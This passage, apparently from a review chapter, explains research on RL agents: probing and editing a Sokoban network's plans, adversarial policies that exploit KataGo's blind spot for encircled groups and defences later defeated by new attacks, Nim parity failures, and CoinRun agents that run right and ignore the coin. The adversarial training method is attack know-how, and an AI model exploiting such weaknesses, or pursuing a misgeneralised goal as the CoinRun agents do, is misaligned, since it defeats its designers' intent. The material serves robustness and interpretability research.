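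The agent had no way to stand still, so Taufeeque and colleagues suspected it was pacing in cycles to gain computing time. To test this, they gave the network six extra steps to compute before its first move. About 75 percent of the early cycles disappeared, and the network solved 4.7 percent more levels.

The researchers also held the agent still just as a cycle was about to begin, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60 percent of levels, the agent then followed the path it would have taken after the cycle for at least 30 moves, which is as long as a typical solution. The walking was therefore mostly unnecessary, as long as the network had the same time to plan.

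In a third experiment, they retrained the network with an extra action that did nothing and carried a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent used this action, but the total number of steps it spent pacing and waiting stayed about the same.

The extra time mostly prevented premature pushes. On levels that the network solved only when given six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without those steps.

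The reward explains why training did not eliminate pacing. Finishing a level earns 10 points, and the discount factor is 0.97. Suppose the agent can expect a return of 5 if it starts pushing at once. If it first walks a two-step cycle, its return is

−0.1 − 0.97 × 0.1 + 0.97² × V

where V is the return it can expect after the cycle. Pacing pays if V is above about 5.5. For six steps, V would have to exceed about 6.7. Solving 4.7 percent more levels is worth only about half a point per level, so pacing for six steps on every level would lose points. It pays only if the agent does it selectively, when its plan is not ready.

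Some cycles have other causes. About a quarter of the early ones still occurred despite the forced wait. An agent that has made a level unsolvable also goes round in circles until time runs out. An observer who sees only the agent's movements can't tell these cases apart.

### Reading the plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design for whatever it was computing. In their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They began by probing for two concepts, each of which applies to a single square:

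- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. A square's correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after an episode ended.

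Their simplest probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores at one square, with one weight per number for each of the five answers, or 160 weights in total. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the board itself. Most squares have the value "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. They therefore used the macro F1 score, which counts all five answers equally.

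The probes that read the network did far better than those that read the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares barely improved the network probes, so the network stores its prediction of what will happen on each square at the matching position in its own grid.

When the researchers drew the probe's outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although an arrow was sometimes missing. The routes took shape over several ticks. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several often grew at once. In one level, the arrows first followed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then changed to a longer one. In another, the plan switched a box to a different target. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, the arrows matched its later moves increasingly well.

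Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes in their 2024 paper to track the plan during pacing. On hard levels, the F1 score for box directions was 51 percent when a cycle began, compared with 68 percent at the same point in episodes without one. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points otherwise. The low starting score fits the idea that the agent paces when its plan is not ready. The faster improvement is weaker evidence, because a poor plan has more room to improve.

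More recent work supports the idea that the network carries its planning over from one move to the next. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) applied the probes of Bush and colleagues to new recurrent Sokoban agents with two and four layers. The four-layer agent's plan was more complete at first, but the two-layer agent's plan caught up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost equally well. *Looped Actor* (2026) tests policies with a built-in pause. They repeat their computation and then halt before acting, which should reduce an agent's need to pace.

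### Writing a different plan into the network

Because probes show only correlations, Bush and colleagues also changed the plan and watched what the agent did. To write an answer k into a square, they added the probe's weights for that answer, wₖ, to the numbers g that the network stores there:

g′ = g + wₖ

This raises the probe's score for k by the sum of its squared weights, so the probe's reading changes almost automatically. Only the agent's behaviour can show whether the network uses the information.

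The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They wrote "never" into squares on the short route and a direction into the square where the long route began. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent, and in another 200 they were for a box. Each set was made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a control, they added random numbers of similar size.

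| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often in some cases, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. Their success also varied widely between the five sets of random numbers. Even so, the probe weights did much better in every layer.

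These levels were simple and purpose-built. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test by changing single steps of the network's plan on difficult standard levels. They redirected a box in 49 percent of cases, and many of the failures were pushes that would have left the box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted success in any of them. Changing the agent's own direction worked in only 7 percent of cases, or 21 percent when success in any direction counted. Once they stopped interfering, the network usually returned to a better plan.

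### How the weights build a plan

Probes can reveal a plan without revealing how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of this process to the network's weights. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 hold parts of the plan directly, so researchers can read it without a probe. One channel, for example, has high values on the squares from which a box will move right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, which lets the network plan two pushes in different directions across the same square.

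To check these labels, the researchers erased what the 59 path channels carried over from one step to the next, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. The number of channels does not fully explain this difference, because doing the same to a random 37 of the path channels reduced the share by 41.3 percent.

The network builds a plan in four stages, which overlap in time:

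1. Weights that read the board put high values beside the boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Extending a path straight ahead is easier than turning a corner, because the weights for turning are smaller.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend paths also carry these values back along a path, which erases a route that leads nowhere.
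4. Where two routes leave the same square, the channels for their directions suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

This account explains why the network struggles on larger boards. Its plans faded with distance, and it failed on zigzag corridors in grids larger than 15 by 15. As an invented example, suppose a value is multiplied by 0.9 each time the network extends the plan by one square. After 15 squares, a value of 1 would shrink to 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved such levels up to 25 by 25. In the example, this would raise the factor to 1.08, so the value would no longer fade. Stronger boosts could make the channels' activity chaotic.

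The account also predicts when the agent will choose a worse route. The network normally finds short routes, but nothing in the path channels seems to represent a route's length. It picks short routes because they are usually the first to connect a box to a target. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When they left three squares to fill on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one. Correctly predicting these choices is better evidence for the account than explaining what the agent has already done.

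### How complete the explanation is

Researchers can now explain most of how the network routes a single box, and they have strong evidence that pacing gives it more time to compute. They know less about how it coordinates the four boxes. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back to the first. This saves walking, but the 2025 account does not explain how or when the agent switches. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the plan for no apparent reason. Some of these changes may result from near-ties between options, as in Atari games. Also, 21 of the network's 96 channels have no label.

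Parts of the explanation have also changed. Bush and colleagues described the process as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value, because they could not find values attached to plans. But in 2025 they found that competing paths suppress each other and that a path's strength works somewhat like a value.

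An observer who only wants to know what the agent will do next may not need a complete account of its mechanism. The 2024 probe for box directions predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Knowing why the agent paces is also useful, because a designer who mistook pacing for a fault and prevented it would probably make the agent play worse.

### What the explanation cost

Six years passed between the first paper on the network and the explanation of its weights, and several research groups contributed. Even reproducing the original training was difficult. But the first network of a kind should take the most work to explain. Taufeeque and colleagues used their hand-made labels to design an automatic method, which found similar path channels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. The weights that extend paths looked alike in all of them, and most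 of the networks showed the same competition between directions.

AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of six language-model agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed internal plans. The agents had no web access and were supposed to rediscover the findings of Bush and colleagues, whose study Chung had also worked on. They recovered 8.33 of 11 findings on average over three runs. They were good at finding concepts with probes but weaker at using them to change behaviour, and they missed that the network searches from both boxes and targets. The language models may have seen the original paper in training, so the score could overstate what they would achieve on a network nobody had studied. An author of the original study also rated 24 of the agents' other research proposals and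 gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5.

### Why this network was easier than most

With 1.29 million weights, the network is slightly smaller than the Atari network from 2015. Its layout probably matters more than its size. Each link between two channels is a block of nine weights that the network applies at every square, so an explanation of one block holds for the whole board. In the Atari network, most weights lead to units that have no fixed place on the screen.

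The final stage of the Sokoban network, which turns the channels into a move, has about 0.8 million weights. Taufeeque and colleagues could replace this stage with a probe of 135 weights that chose the same action 78 percent of the time.

Bush and colleagues also had a good idea of which concepts to look for, because in Sokoban the whole board is visible, each move affects only nearby squares, and a good plan is a set of routes that anyone can draw. They found further evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

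### Is opacity permanent?

A policy may have no known short, true account of its choices, either because nobody has found one or because none exists. More research could resolve the opacity in the first case. If no such account exists, research can still produce better predictions and partial explanations, but the policy will stay opaque.

The Sokoban network is evidence for the first view. In 2019 researchers could only infer from its behaviour that it planned, but by 2025 they could point to the weights that extend a route and the ones that cancel it. The explanation also became simpler as they moved from probes to channels that people can read directly. Although nobody had designed the network to be understood, training on reward alone produced an orderly method in five separate networks.

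One argument for the opposing view is that this case was favourable. The network stores a plan in the shape of the board, so success with it is weak evidence about networks that do not. Other policies may resemble the linear one with a thousand equal contributions, which has no short explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues note that research on large language models mostly explains simpler algorithms than the one in their network, and that the most extensive explanations hold only for particular prompts. A practical objection is that if developers replace their models faster than researchers can explain them, users will find the models opaque even if an explanation is possible in principle.

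One deep RL policy has become much less opaque, which is enough to reject the claim that such policies are opaque by nature. It does not show that every policy has a short explanation. Guez and colleagues also trained a recurrent network whose memory was a plain list of numbers, with no grid to match the board, and it solved 74 percent of the test levels. Explaining that network equally well would show how much the success in explaining the first one depended on its grid layout.

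## KataGo's blind spot: superhuman play and elementary blunders

The Sokoban agent's pacing looks like a mistake but helps it play well. KataGo, the Go program that Shin Jin-seo faced in 2026, makes real mistakes. It can dominate most of a game and then lose through a blunder that a beginner would avoid. Researchers have trained opponents to provoke this blunder. They have also tested several defenses, but new versions of the attack have usually defeated them.

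### A threat that a beginner can count

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. Beginners learn in their first lesson that when the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

In a hypothetical position, 20 black stones form a square ring, six to a side, with white stones inside and outside it. The ring has three liberties left and it is White's turn. White needs three moves to capture the ring, so Black has two turns to save it. Black can usually do so by capturing the white stones inside, which have few liberties of their own. If Black plays elsewhere both times, White captures all 20 stones and the whole 6-by-6 block goes to White instead of Black. That is a swing of 72 points in a game that can be decided by half a point.

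In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe a typical game in which KataGo played black. Its opponent, a program they call an adversary, opened so badly that KataGo put its own chance of winning above 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary started a small group that looked doomed. KataGo surrounded this group with a ring of stones, and from move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that someone with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo often plays elsewhere instead. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

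### How the researchers trained the adversary

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of through self-play, and it learned only from its own side of the games. When the adversary looked ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could query KataGo's network but not read the weights.

The adversary began with random weights and would have lost every game to a strong opponent. So it trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally against versions that searched more deeply.

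The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It led KataGo to pass when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary, and it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. On average, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new adversary from scratch. It learned to build rings, using about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

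| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that this version of KataGo is stronger than any human when it examines 128 positions per move. Examining ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Search makes the attack less reliable, but no practical amount of search prevents it. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost, it still picked a losing move after examining a billion positions.

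The adversary is otherwise a weak player, ranking at the level of a novice after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. Novices can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so no single scale of strength can rank all four.

### Other programs, and a person without a computer

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

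Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and carried out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), an account for general readers, notes that such positions rarely occur in human games but are easy to create on purpose.

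A person can learn the attack from game records, so the weakness must be fairly general. An attack that depended on one exact sequence of moves would have failed as soon as the opposing program replied differently. Pelrine could also foresee KataGo's blunder without knowing anything about its weights, so the program was easy to predict in this one respect, even though it was opaque.

### Attempts at repair

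David Wu, who created KataGo, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from hand-picked positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained KataGo, and it won 47 percent of games by using a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair after another year of training, along with two of their own. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

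| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring with many loose stones | 512 | 81% |
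| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't require a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It would need to capture one stone in return, but the rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids.

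The defences helped KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds in nearly every game after nine rounds. But people see only subtle differences between the old rings and the new ones, and those differences make the attack no harder to stop, so the program had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. It had also become weaker at ordinary play, and the original KataGo won 66 percent of games against it. Except for the attack on the transformer, which had trained only briefly, each attack in the table took 5 to 26 percent as much computing as went into the program it beat.

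A later design looks more promising, but its test was easier. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They played 720 games from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The original adversary won 70 percent of its games against a purely convolutional network and 24 percent against the mixed one. Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network, although new attackers had defeated the other repairs.

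### What goes wrong inside the network

Wu proposed a likely cause in the discussion of the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points. Such a network could count a long group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This would count each liberty once along a line of stones, where the totals stop at the ends, but in a ring the totals would keep circulating and the network would count the same liberties again.

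In the ring of 20 stones with three liberties, the total at any stone after 30 layers would cover 30 stones in each direction plus the stone itself, or 61 in all. That is about three times round the ring, so the network would count nine liberties instead of three and judge the ring safe. To count correctly, it would have to track which stones it had already counted, which takes more of its capacity. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, so training rarely penalized a shortcut that works in all the others.

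Wu was more than 70 percent confident that this account is broadly right, though he had not traced the calculation in the weights. His main evidence was that KataGo's misjudgement disappeared when he edited positions to break the ring but left the stones inside it surrounded.

Wang and colleagues found related evidence in the network's activity when they changed the colour of one stone, breaking a ring without changing who was winning or the best move. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the whole board. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a version that had trained on rings, but they showed no unusual change when the ring was already broken. These channels clearly respond to rings, but they may only reflect an error that arises earlier, because the two versions of KataGo begin to differ several layers before that. To find out, researchers would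 have to alter the channels and watch what KataGo plays, as others did with the Sokoban network's plan.

The transformer result suggests that convolution alone is not to blame. A transformer does not need to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour, yet Tseng and colleagues' version also misjudged rings. It could still have learned a similar shortcut if that shortcut never lost it games in training. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect self-play. KataGo trained against a copy of itself that misjudged rings in the same way, so neither side learned to attack them and few games exposed the error. Wu's repair fits this explanation, since adding a tiny share of ring positions to the training changed KataGo's evaluations dramatically within two months.

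Limited look-ahead may explain why some of the newer attacks work. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work on defences, suggests that these attacks delay the collapse until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect. If so, deeper search should help. It does help against the ring with many loose stones, where the attacker's win rate falls from 81 percent when KataGo searches 512 positions per move to 4 percent at 4,096. It helps much less against the larger ring, where the rate falls only from 75 percent at 4,096 positions to 56 percent at 65,536. In all of these explanations, KataGo has the right goal, winning the game, but misjudges the position.

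### Nim: a simple rule that self-play misses

Large rings are rare in Go, which helps explain why KataGo never learned to judge them. Self-play can also fail on common positions, as it does in the much simpler game of Nim. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Mathematicians have known the winning rule since 1901. Write each heap as a sum of fours, twos and ones, using each at most once (larger heaps also need eights, and so on). Then add up each column. If every total is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise that player can win. With heaps of 1, 3 and 5, the totals are:

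| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3 |

All three totals are odd, so the player to move can win. The only winning move is to take three counters from the heap of five, which leaves 1, 3 and 2, with totals of 0, 2 and 2. Whatever the opponent does next makes at least one total odd, and the player can make them all even again, until no counters remain. But with one more counter in the last heap, the ones would total 3 and the opponent could win by taking the single counter.

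Neural networks have difficulty learning parity, which is whether a total is odd or even. Suppose a Nim position has 50 heaps, each equally likely to hold one counter or none. The player to move wins if the number of counters is odd. Someone who can see 49 of the heaps can predict the result no better than someone who can see none. In Go, by contrast, seeing most of the board usually gives a good idea of who is ahead. Training gradually strengthens whatever helps a network predict a little better, and in Nim a partial count doesn't help at all.

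Zhou and Riis (2022) argue in *Impartial Games* that self-play makes this worse. The value network learns from who won each game, but weak players often lose from winning positions, so many of its examples are labeled wrongly. Even a modest share of wrong labels can leave the network no better than chance at learning parity. Its poor evaluations then lead the search to poor moves, which the policy network learns to imitate, so the cycle of improvement that worked in chess and Go never starts.

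Zhou and Riis trained a program in the style of AlphaZero on boards with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. They tested how often its value network could tell a winning position from a losing one:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, the same as guessing |

The policy network got worse in the same way. With seven heaps, it picked a winning move hardly more often than a random player would, even though the researchers used twice as much search as for five heaps. They tested only one type of small network, so a larger one might handle a few more heaps. Still, seven-heap Nim is tiny compared with Go, and a person with a pencil can work out the right move in a minute.

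In chess, search often compensates for this weakness. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero on a position designed to work like a small game of Nim. Its policy network assigned a 50 percent probability to a losing pawn move, but the search found the winning move after examining only a few positions.

Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) connects the Nim results with the blind spots in Go, but the likely causes differ. KataGo's training included too few rings, and its judgement of them improved when Wu added more. Every game the Nim program played included positions that depend on parity, yet it did not learn the rule.

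### What an average leaves out

A program's measured strength is an average over the positions its games reach. If a share pᵢ of games is of kind i and the program wins a fraction sᵢ of them, its overall win rate is the sum of pᵢsᵢ.

Suppose a program loses every game with a large ring and wins all the others. If rings occur in one game in 1,000, its success rate is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0, or 99.9 percent, and someone who tests it in 1,000 games has a 37 percent chance of never seeing a ring. If an opponent can produce a ring in 97 percent of games, the same program's success rate falls to 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0, or 3 percent, solely because the mix of positions has changed.

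A training method that rewards average results will also favour a small general improvement over a fix for the ring problem. Fixing the problem completely would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the program's average win rate. Improving from 50 to 50.2 percent in ordinary games against an equal opponent would add about twice as much.

More ordinary testing does little to solve this. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the ring before their adversary did. Finding such a fault requires a person or program to search for positions where the network fails.

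Zhou and Riis similarly distinguish two levels of mastery. A "champion" wins from the normal starting position, whereas an "expert" finds the best move in any position that can arise. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. A champion needs to memorise only the first move, which is to take both counters from the larger heap. After that, every move removes a single counter, so neither player can make a mistake. An expert must also know what to do when the heap of two remains beside any number of single counters, which depends on whether that number is odd or even. Matches begin from the normal starting position, so they test whether a program is a champion but can't measure how far it is from being an expert.

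### Do people have blind spots too?

Professionals also blunder, and KataGo's critics may be holding it to a standard that no person meets. One participant in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* compares the attack to querying a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him. Such a search would probably find weaknesses in Carlsen too. Nobody can run that experiment on a person, so there is no direct evidence that human experts could withstand a similar attack.

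Tseng and colleagues propose calling a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could never reliably get a much better result by taking over some of its decisions without hindsight. Mistakes that people would also make do not count against the program. KataGo fails this test because an amateur who took over at the right moment would save the ring almost every time.

People also learn from their losses. A player who lost a large ring of stones would count its liberties in the next game, but KataGo's weights stay fixed between games, so Pelrine could keep winning with the same idea. People also have some sense of which positions other people find hard. KataGo fails in positions that people find easy, so users can't predict these failures from how hard a position seems to them.

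Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Average strength matters most to someone who studies ordinary games with KataGo, and checking the liberties of any large ring by hand removes much of the remaining risk. That check is not enough against an opponent who steers the game toward KataGo's weaknesses, because some of them don't involve rings. The gift attack didn't, and users had no reason to look for it until researchers trained a program that found it.

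## CoinRun: inferring what an agent is after by watching it

KataGo blunders while pursuing the right goal, but an agent can also skilfully pursue a goal that nobody intended. If the intended and unintended goals are in the same place, an observer sees only success. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level rather than to collect the coin that lay there. Researchers discovered this by moving the coin. Others have since looked for goals inside these agents' networks and tested whether explanations help people identify them.

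### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game designed to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past enemies and other obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes.

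In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on new levels with the coin placed at random. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, because the coin often lies in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A crude program that switched at random between running right, jumping right and pressing right and down collected it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small lead may come entirely from getting killed or stuck less often. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping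 against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and also made the coin invisible. Their agents earned nearly the same reward as when they could see the coin, so they were collecting coins mostly by accident. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

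### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its reward defined. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a badly chosen reward, such as the bonus that rewarded simulated humanoids for standing still. CoinRun's reward is correct, because the agent receives it only for getting the coin.

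Armstrong and colleagues state the definition using two rewards, the intended reward R and another reward R′. In the training levels, the agent behaves like both a policy that maximises R and one that maximises R′. In the new levels, it behaves only like the one that maximises R′.

Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that it could learn to do so with a little extra training. They define a goal as a task that the agent's behaviour performs well, whether or not the network contains any representation of a goal.

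An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and collected one penalty after another, whereas doing nothing would have scored about zero.

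### Why watching the training levels was not enough

An observer can use Bayes' rule here too, as in Dragan and Srinivasa's model of legibility. After watching a run τ, the observer's odds between the two goals are

P(coin | τ) / P(right | τ) = [P(τ | coin) / P(τ | right)] × [P(coin) / P(right)]

In a training level, an agent with either goal would make the same run. The ratio in the first bracket is therefore 1, and the odds don't change whether the observer watches one level or 100,000. Most people would start by favouring "get the coin", because they know what the reward is for, and they would see no evidence against it in the training levels.

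Suppose the coin has been moved, and an agent that seeks coins would get it in 95 percent of levels, while an agent that goes right would get it in 55 percent. Each coin collected multiplies the odds that the agent seeks coins by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. Each coin missed divides them by 0.45/0.05, or 9. If the agent collects three coins and misses two, the evidence favours "go right" by about 16 to 1, even though the agent got most of the coins.

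This calculation compares only the goals the observer has thought of. Each level also ends in a wall, so the agent might have been trying to reach that. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "go right" better than "reach the wall".

The agent's value estimates would have suggested a different goal. Its network has one output that chooses actions and another that estimates value, which training uses to judge those actions. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference to it. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall. Someone inferring the goal from it would have expected the agent to stop there, but the agent kept going.

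Sometimes the training levels also leave the designer's goal unclear. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, which is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour.

### How much variety is enough

Langosco and colleagues found that agents sought the coin much more reliably when 2 percent of the training levels had it in a random place. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position evenly across the last 20 percent of every level, and their agents then coped with coins anywhere. Agents needed more variation in a maze game where a mouse had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite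 large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a condition under which a few such levels can fail to help, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and one training level in 200 separates the two goals. A policy that always goes right might earn 0 in that level and 1 in the others, averaging 0.995. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can stop at this policy. Goal misgeneralisation remains possible whenever the share of levels that separate the goals is no larger than this margin. Whether it happens also depends on which of the nearly optimal policies the network learns most easily, and the theorem doesn't cover that. KataGo's blind spot for rings persisted through training for a similar reason.

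Their remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. A policy's regret in a level is the gap between its return and the best possible return there. A second program keeps looking for levels where the agent's regret is high. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high when the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more levels like that. In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible cannot misgeneralise on any mix of levels from the same generator. In experiments, existing versions of the method did better than ordinary training but still failed sometimes.

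The guarantee holds only if the generator can put the cheese elsewhere and the reward is still correct when it does. The original CoinRun always put the coin at the far right, so searching its levels could not have exposed the problem.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity by asking a person. Their company's proprietary algorithm used levels with moved coins, where it received no reward, to produce two candidate rewards. A person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected 71.70 percent of the coins, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent.

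### Finding a coin detector inside the network

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined a network that played an earlier version of CoinRun, with the coin in its usual place. They combined the channels of a middle layer into a few features and looked at where on the screen each was most active. Some features responded to coins, and others to enemies, platform edges or the buzzsaws that kill the character. The researchers then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the network's estimated value, which in this game is roughly its chance of finishing the level.

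This explained some puzzling errors. In one frame the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Most of the failures the researchers studied also made sense on close inspection. For example, the network had no memory, so when an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw, the agent jumped as if the buzzsaw were not there.

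To test their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels, while other failures hardly changed. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, they killed it in 32.20 percent of levels. The edited agent must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

Finding a coin detector in the agent's network does not show that the agent seeks coins. In training, the coin also marked the end of the level, so an agent that only goes right could use it as a landmark. To tell whether the agent seeks the coin or only goes right, researchers would still have to move the coin or change the detector's output and see where the agent goes.

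Hilton and colleagues also found that networks trained on more levels were easier to interpret. Two researchers judged, on average, 20 percent of the features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and 84 percent in those trained on 100,000. The networks trained on 100 levels completed about 63 percent of new levels, and those trained on 100,000 completed about 99 percent. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call the link between the variety of training levels and interpretability highly unproven.

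### Redirecting a mouse in a maze

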